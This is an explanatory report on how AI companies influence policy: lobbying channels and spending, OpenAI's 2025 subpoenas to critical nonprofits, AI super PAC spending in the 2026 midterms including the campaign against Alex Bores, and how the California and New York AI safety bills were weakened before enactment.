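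Critics think Stigler claimed too much, since many rules do protect the public. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Even a useful safety rule can favour large companies, because they can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Industries that AI threatens could also use regulation for their own benefit, as Stigler described. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a central AI regulator could serve lawyers, media companies or other professions that want to hold AI back.

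Stigler explains what industries want, but says less about how lobbyists spend their time. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) starts from two puzzles. The first is that if lobbying worked by trading donations for votes, the prices would be implausibly low. One careful study of two American farm bills found that farm groups had bought votes by raising their donations by only $180 and $130. The second is that lobbyists mostly talk to legislators who already agree with them, when persuasion would require spending most of their time on undecided ones.

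Hall and Deardorff argue that legislators have more goals than time. A lobbyist gives a friendly legislator free research, political intelligence and labour, so the legislator can do more for a cause they already share. This also explains why legislators welcome think tanks that have no money to donate. If the theory is right, an AI company gains much more by helping a friendly senator write an amendment than by arguing with a hostile one.

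### Blocking a rule, weakening it or using it against rivals

Stigler was mainly interested in rules that protect established companies from competition. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most of whom worried instead that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One thought legal barriers would be pointless because a single training run can cost a billion dollars, which already keeps most newcomers out.

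Companies may still want rules that cost their rivals more. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company might lobby for a law requiring what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Suppliers and their customers can also want opposite rules. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on the GAIN AI Act, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The bill would make American chip makers offer their chips to American buyers first. This would help companies that need chips, such as Anthropic, but could cost Nvidia foreign sales. A company can favour such a rule for security reasons and also profit from it.

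Wei and colleagues count industry influence as capture only if it produces a policy that harms the public interest, so blocking a bad bill does not count. But people disagree about what the public interest is, and the study's interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. When interviewed in January and February 2024, most of them did not think that companies had captured US AI policy.

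### The main methods

Wei and colleagues also asked which channels of influence mattered most in AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of company leaders and engineers | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
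| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Obstructing procedures | 1 |
| Overloading officials with information | 1 |

These numbers reflect what experts noticed, not how often companies use each channel or how well it works. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The industry also lobbied much less then. OpenAI reported three lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics.

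The most direct method is to propose the wording of a law. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, companies sought a broad exemption for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. They also wanted a higher compute threshold for classifying a model as advanced. Raising this threshold can free a developer from most of its obligations without anyone having to argue against safety.

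Few lawmakers can judge such a number without help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that they turn to experts, who often work for the dominant companies. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 Politico report that Google and Microsoft were among the funders of technical staff working on AI in Congress. A former staffer said that extra expertise made offices somewhat less likely to choose the most extreme regulation. Such staff may spot unworkable ideas, or they may share the industry's assumptions.

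When a US agency proposes a rule, it generally has to invite written comments and consider them. In 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI consultations, businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). The study looked for signs of a possible lobbying tactic, in which a company overwhelms officials with technical material that only its own experts can assess. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society and government bodies contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

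Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so companies may leave formal legal argument to the associations that represent them. Citing less doesn't necessarily make companies less influential, since they can describe their own systems without citing anyone, and earlier research that Tran and colleagues review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

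Companies also pay for some of the research that others cite. One AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues about talking with a small group of strong critics of corporate influence at a conference on fairness in AI. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, a large share said they had. A company can benefit from such ties without changing anyone's conclusions, by giving money or advisory board seats to academics who already agree with it, much as lobbyists in Hall and Deardorff's account help friendly legislators.

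Trade associations can present one position as the consensus of a whole industry. A congressional staffer said these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The Data Center Coalition, a trade association for data centre developers, raised its lobbying spending from $125,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $360,000 in the third. TechNet, another association, spent $25 million on an advertising campaign about good uses of AI, about seven times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

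Former officials know who makes a decision and whom that person trusts. Cédric O, once France's minister for digital affairs and a critic of the technology industry, joined the French AI developer Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the AI Act that would have covered the company. In Washington, the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide may have had nothing to do with this, since Microsoft is large enough to be invited anyway.

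### Innovation, the patchwork and threats to leave

Agenda-setting came first in the interviews, and much of it consists of repeating a few arguments until lawmakers use them too. Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and found that 49 contained arguments that served to justify industry influence. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

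These counts are rough. The researchers drew a quarter of the articles from a collection they had built around capture, and the rest came from Reuters. Two people labelled each article for methods of capture, and at first they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion. The researchers' list of methods is also much broader than lobbying and includes breaking existing laws.

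Another common argument is that separate state laws would create a "patchwork" that makes compliance difficult. Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all used it against state regulation, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Different definitions and deadlines in every state would cost companies money and do little for safety. But a strict federal law would end the patchwork as well as a weak one, so it matters whether a company making this argument also supports federal rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies present AI as vital to national security, which makes almost any delay sound dangerous.

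A company can also threaten to leave a market. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Birhane and colleagues report that companies have withheld digital services to put pressure on regulators. Such a threat is believable only if leaving would cost the company less than complying, and that is unlikely in a market as large as Europe.

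### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas demanding documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One recipient was Encode, a three-person group that had worked on California's AI safety law. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in early August OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, personally.

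Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, received similar demands. He said OpenAI wanted what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed OpenAI's restructuring. He wrote that he would have given a simple answer if the company had only asked whether Elon Musk funded him, according to Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025).

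OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal fight with Musk, who was suing the company. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said Encode had sided with Musk in the case and that OpenAI wanted to find out about conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed the California bill and said the company had only submitted comments on harmonising it with other standards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

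Encode's support for Musk gave OpenAI a real reason to ask about Musk's money, but a much weaker one to ask the Midas Project which journalists and congressional offices it had talked to. Whatever OpenAI intended, a group of three people has to find lawyers and search its records, while a large company already has staff for this. Lawmakers and employees may also hesitate to confide in a group if OpenAI could later obtain their messages.

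### What companies report spending

US law requires companies to report their federal lobbying spending each quarter. The table shows their spending for the second quarter of 2026. The first four figures come from *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms*, and the rest from Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*.

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
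|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.36 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million |

The AI developers spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing much faster. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more in those six months than in all of 2025.

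In the third quarter Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by POGO, a government watchdog. POGO seems to count more spending than the table does, because its figures imply about $6.1 million for the three companies in the second quarter, compared with $4.4 million in the table. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work for all clients in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

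These sums are tiny for the companies. Anthropic spent less than 0.02% of its revenue on lobbying in the second quarter. Each company's total covers every subject it lobbies on, so Meta's includes privacy and children's online safety. Reports on federal lobbying omit lobbying of state governments, grants to universities and most advertising. Companies list the subjects they discussed but don't have to disclose which side they took. Election spending is separate and much larger. AI companies and their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

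Safety groups spent far less on lobbying than the technology industry, according to figures published in 2024. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation* (2025) repeats those figures, which put one technology trade association's lobbying at $2.7 million and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's at $80,000. The gap may have changed since. Not all company lobbying opposes regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists, for example, also work on AI safety standards.

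Other opponents of AI companies are better funded. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect copyright, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. This fits Olson's argument. A few record companies know exactly what they could lose, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm nearly everyone, and most people will not hire a lobbyist to prevent it.

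### Why influence is hard to prove

Lobbying can appear to change votes when it has not. Suppose that 60 of 100 senators already oppose a safety bill, and a company lobbies 40 of those 60 without changing anyone's mind. All 40 vote against the bill, compared with 20 of the 60 senators the company did not lobby. It is just as easy to miss an effect that lobbying does have. If the company helps an ally write an amendment that removes the bill's main requirement, it may change the law substantially without changing anyone's opinion.

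Companies are also likely to spend money where they expect to win, so their success rate is a poor measure of their power. Some of their biggest successes may go unrecorded, because a lawmaker who expects fierce opposition may never introduce a bill.

It is hard to tell whether lobbying caused a policy change. Nvidia raised its lobbying budget from about $640,000 to $4.9 million while the government was blocking sales of the company's most advanced chips to China, and the Trump administration later allowed sales of the H200 there. Nvidia's arguments may have changed the policy, but the administration wanted to sell more American technology abroad and might have made the same decision anyway. Similarly, Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws gave several companies what they had asked for, but the White House had already promised to remove regulatory barriers.

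Evidence from federal agencies is no clearer. According to Tran and colleagues, studies that compare large numbers of comments with the final rules find weak links at best. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies seem to cite many comments to protect a rule in court, so a company's name in the final document is weak evidence that its comment changed the rule.

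Private documents and successive drafts of a law are better evidence of influence. Researchers can use them to check whether a company's wording appears in the next draft and whether anyone else had asked for the same change. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained documents about the AI Act and concluded that technology companies had reduced safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main products. A change that a company influenced may still be a good one.

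### When lobbying improves a law

Companies know things about their models that nobody else does, and lawmakers need some of that knowledge. For example, if a rule covered every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, an engineer at an AI company could point out that it might miss dangerous models made by distillation, which takes far less compute. The same engineer could also argue for a higher threshold that would exempt the company's next product, and both arguments may be technically sound.

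A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a cryptocurrency exchange had sent Congress former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. These officials gave "a mix of genuinely helpful information" and points that suited the company. A lawmaker who refused to meet such people would probably write worse laws. Wei and colleagues instead recommend more technical staff and independent funding for government and civil society, so that lawmakers can check companies' claims with someone who has no stake in the answer.

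## Election spending by the AI industry and its opponents

Besides lobbying officeholders, AI companies, their investors and their critics spend money to influence who gets elected. In the 2026 midterm elections they did so mainly through *super PACs*, US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Most super PACs buy advertisements for or against a candidate. All of them must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

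Some nonprofits can also spend money on politics without naming their donors. Campaign Legal Center calls this "dark money". If such a nonprofit gives $10 million to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and voters may never learn who provided the money. A newly created company can hide the source in the same way. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

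### How one race can deter legislators elsewhere

Suppose a super PAC spends $8 million attacking the sponsor of an AI safety bill, while 100 legislators elsewhere (an invented number) are considering similar bills. Attacking all of them would cost $800 million, but the first $8 million may discourage many of them if each thinks they might be next. Few voters notice a bill that nobody introduces, so a legislator loses little by dropping the idea. The group's unspent money adds to the threat because it shows that the group could do the same again.

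*Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, as saying that these groups spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians". A group that supports regulation can also use its spending to encourage legislators, by showing them that they will have help if the industry attacks them.

The AI industry copied this method from cryptocurrency companies. In 2024 the crypto industry's main super PAC, Fairshake, spent tens of millions of dollars attacking candidates who wanted strict rules and helping friendly ones in both parties. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Trump won Ohio easily that year, so Brown might have lost anyway, but other lawmakers could see that they might lose their seats if they opposed the crypto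 industry.

Fairshake also claimed that 91% of its candidates had won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that Fairshake inflates this number by spreading small sums across races its candidates were going to win anyway. In 2026 its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its overall success rate was again 91%, but it was only 56% in the races where the money could have made a difference. The industry spent $64 million trying to stop Brown from returning to the Senate in 2026, but he won.

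### Who paid, and for what

Leading the Future, a political spending network, launched in August 2025. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network supports light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) says it aims to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

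The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and also has a super PAC for each party. KERA News (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws "without adequate federal safeguards". By November Anthropic had given $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

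Anthropic's restriction matters less than it seems to, because a nonprofit that uses Anthropic's money for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to a super PAC that supported a single candidate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who accept it. Their supporters include technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

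Meta concentrated on elections in the states, whose legislators write most of the rules it opposes. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own committees, and that California Leads, a committee it shares with Google, had another $10 million. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), an online tracker, counted only $1.9 million of spending by Meta's groups up to 22 June.

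Reports of AI money in the election often mix up promises, donations and spending. White points out in *Tech Influence Watch* that adding them together counts the same dollars more than once, because the money passes from donors to committees and then to elections.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than $140 million | What Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised by April 2026 |
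| More than $75 million | What Leading the Future itself had raised by the summer |
| $40 million | Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action, not for use on elections |
| $27.9 million | Spending on federal candidates by industry super PACs, to 6 November |
| $44.4 million | Spending on federal candidates by super PACs that want stronger rules, to 6 November |
| Just over $20 million | What Leading the Future had left after the election |

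The $140 million figure comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Gage's two spending totals, based on FEC records, add up to $72.3 million. White's tracker has a higher figure for AI super PACs' spending, $79 million, probably because it counts a slightly different set of groups. Either total could still change, since committees had until 3 December to file their post-election reports.

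Safety groups spent far less than the AI industry on lobbying, but super PACs that favored stronger rules spent more on federal candidates than the industry's super PACs did. Much of that money went to one primary in Manhattan.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future made him its first major target and pledged in November 2025 to stop him. The Manhattan seat he sought was safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary in June 2026 was the decisive contest.

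Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Rogelberg puts the total on his side at $19 million, including spending by other groups that favour safety rules. Both networks campaigned on other contentious issues and largely avoided AI, so few voters would have learned from the advertisements what the two sides disagreed about. Bores's campaign sent a cease-and-desist letter calling the attacks false and defamatory.

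Bores, whom Leading the Future had opposed, came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher also supports AI regulation. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told both AI companies that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

It's unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode, the advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Calvin thinks the backlash brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores's allies also spent about $19 million on him in the same months, which could explain much of the rise. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

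Leading the Future attacked the law's main author but not a co-sponsor, so legislators in other states could conclude that it may be safer to vote for a bill than to lead the work on it. But a legislator who leads might now attract more money in support than in opposition. On the same day, Doug Fiefia won a Republican primary for Utah's state senate. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he campaigned partly on the issue of AI money in politics.

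### Two cheaper races in Texas

In Texas, Leading the Future supported friendly candidates in Republican primaries instead of attacking a critic. Its affiliate American Mission had spent about $747,000 on Chris Gober by late February, nearly half of all advertising on his behalf, and about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, according to The Texas Tribune. Both won their nominations.

One advertisement called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It praised his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China" but didn't explicitly mention AI. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found both messages among more than 300 online video campaigns. A network that pays for both has little interest in the argument about Trump and is probably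 trying to win the goodwill of whoever is elected.

American Mission spent less than a sixth as much on the two Texas candidates combined as Leading the Future spent against Bores. In a crowded primary with few advertisements, half a million dollars can make a candidate much better known, though both Texas candidates might have won without it. Neither result is evidence that voters supported the industry's policies, since the advertisements hardly mentioned them.

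### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and gained more than 40 seats in the House. Leading the Future lost all three competitive races that Gage identifies. Its biggest defeat was in South Carolina, where two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

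The network had largely stayed out of close contests. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge, who attributes this to the industry's unpopularity. The network may also have been following Fairshake's practice of supporting likely winners. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First's candidates did better overall, but the results depended mainly on party. The table shows the general election results that Gage lists for each network, except those for Leading the Future's safe seats.

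| Network | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Moskowitz won | Graham, Flint and Buckhout lost |
| Public First | Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener won | Ricketts won; De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer lost |

Every Democrat in the table won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, the networks supported opposing candidates, and the Democrat, backed by Leading the Future, won. These results are not evidence that voters preferred candidates funded by AI safety groups.

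The smaller groups' record looks even better but has the same weakness. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together reported that all 11 of their targets lost, but both had targeted Jon Husted, Brown's opponent in Ohio, so the 11 targets were only ten people. The strong national swing against Republicans could explain the defeats of nine of them, all Republicans, but not that of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez in California.

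Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI did not decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. He still expects the election result to matter for AI policy, because members of Congress will be less afraid of industry super PACs and the new majority is more likely to pass strong AI legislation. That fear could fade even if the super PACs' money had no effect on the vote, since legislators judge the threat by which candidates lost. Scott Wiener, who wrote the California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, is now going to Congress with Public First's support. Leading the Future says it is preparing for 2028, so it could make the threat again in an election that favours its candidates.

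### How much voters care about AI

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has proposed a federal AI law, argues that voters backed AI guardrails in the midterms (Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, which seems to support her claim. But Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises an analysis by the journalist Casey Newton, who puts high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption first, with anger about AI and big technology companies as another strong influence.

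Poll results vary widely with the question asked. In research by Blue Rose with more than 6,000 respondents, AI rose in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. Someone asked directly about AI can sincerely call it a major factor while caring more about many other issues. These results predate the Hugging Face attack in July and the public warnings of September, so AI may have risen in the ranking since.

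The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone worried about electricity bills and someone worried about extinction could give the same answer. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, but that figure doesn't show which risks they had in mind.

Campaign advertisements are better evidence of what candidates thought would win votes, because campaigns usually test messages before paying to broadcast them. The Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races with advertisements about holding technology companies to account. The most common theme linked the companies and their data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned about AI's dangers. The group campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using this message, so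 it has an interest in calling it a success, but its finding about the themes fits the rest of the campaign. In his victory speech, Brown said, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, 2026). Sledge also cites anger about AI's threat to jobs.

### Local votes against data centres

Opposition to data centres was much clearer than opposition to AI in general. In a Gallup poll that Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their local area, mostly because of concerns about the environment and quality of life. On election day, voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Almost 20 of these were in Ohio, and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

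The measures varied in strength. Edgewater in Florida wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry in Ohio set financial and operating conditions for hyperscalers that want tax breaks, according to a report quoted in Merchant's *A generative election* (2026). Such votes tend to happen where residents have already organised against a project, so 40 out of 41 overstates opposition across the country, but the Gallup result suggests that opposition is common elsewhere too. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres. Trump had warned that communities that reject data centres would end up "backwards and poor", TechRadar reported in *SuperPACs are funneling millions of dollars into pro-AI candidates*.

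These voters may do more to slow AI development than the super PACs that wanted to regulate it. Goldman Sachs warned the morning after the election that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data centre capacity. A shortage of sites would hold back many developers at once, so it is closer to the common limit in Gan's model than to one company's restraint. But it would most harm companies that had planned to build in the affected places, and they could move to other states or countries. It would also not make the models in existing data centres safer.

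## How state safety bills were changed before they became law

AI donors took an interest in Scott Wiener and Alex Bores largely because of three state AI safety bills: Wiener's SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, and Bores's RAISE Act in New York. All three lost some of their strongest provisions, and the official texts show which ones.

State legislatures became the main venue for AI safety rules because Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law. Developers are also unlikely to build a separate model for each state, so one large state's rules can affect models everywhere. In August 2024, Anthropic (2024) told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the federal government might be best placed to address catastrophic risks, but that it doubted Congress would act in time.

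### SB 1047 in committee

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), the first version of SB 1047 required safeguards from developers of powerful models and from companies that rent them computing power, and created a state body to oversee them. By July 2024 the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and cost more than $100 million to train. A developer had to test such a model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance, and the state could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

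On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only if legislators changed it substantially. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans, and the state to punish those that had no plan or lied about theirs. A developer whose poor plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so officials might require the wrong ones, while companies that feared liability would look for practices that worked. That incentive is limited, however, because a company cannot pay for more damage than it is worth.

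Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the changes described in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* and with the final text. Calvin wrote the overview while working for one of the bill's sponsors.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the amended bill did |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave its main tasks to an existing agency |
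| Limit penalties before any harm to dishonesty, missing plans and imminent catastrophes | Limited most penalties to actual harm or imminent danger, but let the state seek court orders earlier |
| Judge a developer's care partly by the quality of its safety plan | Did so |
| Drop the rule on uniform prices for compute and models | Dropped it |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Kept them |
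| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | Kept 72 hours |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Kept them, with fewer duties for contracting firms |

Some amendments strengthened the bill. They required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with sensitive parts removed, and allowed the state to set binding rules for auditors.

On 21 August Anthropic wrote to Newsom that the new version was about halfway between the old bill and its own proposal, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". In a letter the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, asked for federal rules instead and warned that the bill could drive talent out of California. Wiener replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Google and Meta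 also wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta, which let anyone download its models, worried about its responsibility for what others did with them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, supported the bill.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 41 votes to 9, as Ghaffary (2024) reported, and the Senate approved the final version the next day. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and to be able to shut their models down quickly.

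Newsom vetoed the bill in late September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also thought the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when people used them for basic tasks.

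The amendments to the bill won over Anthropic but not the other large developers or Governor Newsom. Eight California members of Congress also urged Newsom to reject it, calling the risks it addressed "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

### A milder successor

Newsom then asked a group of academics and policy experts to propose a different approach. One of its three leaders was the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly criticised SB 1047. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" policy. Companies would manage their own risks and disclose how, and outsiders would check.

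SB 53 turned part of this into law. A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law requires developers to explain their safety practices but doesn't set a standard those practices must meet.

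An official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the ways in which legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns" during the summer of 2025. Among other things, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
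- limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm;
- raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million;
- took away the Attorney General's power to update which developers the law covers.

Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, asked for further changes in a joint letter. They called a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error" excessive and wanted at least 60 days to correct violations. They also complained that the bill exempted smaller developers from most of its duties, even though DeepSeek had shown that a small company could build a powerful model.

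Anthropic supported SB 53, writing that without the law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It also wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did. By that account, Anthropic would have to change little to comply.

OpenAI, Google and Meta are not on the committee's list of opponents, although Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* reports that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. OpenAI denied opposing it. The list probably understates opposition from large developers, since trade associations often speak for them.

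SB 53 meets three requests that Anthropic had made without success the year before. It allows 15 days to report an incident, excludes contractors and requires no checks on cloud customers. But it leaves out the shared liability that was central to Anthropic's 2024 proposal.

### New York's renegotiated law

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Like SB 1047, it banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The penalty was up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

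In New York, the governor can delay a decision on a bill until the end of the year to negotiate changes, then sign it on the understanding that the legislature will pass them in a *chapter amendment*. Governor Kathy Hochul has used this method more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its amendment on 27 March 2026.

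The amendment repealed the RAISE Act's entire article and replaced it with a new one, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The new article dropped the ban on risky releases and lowered the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. The new definition can miss these models because it depends only on training compute.

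New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. But according to Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer that is slow to understand what it is seeing, as OpenAI was in the summer of 2026, would therefore have more time to report.

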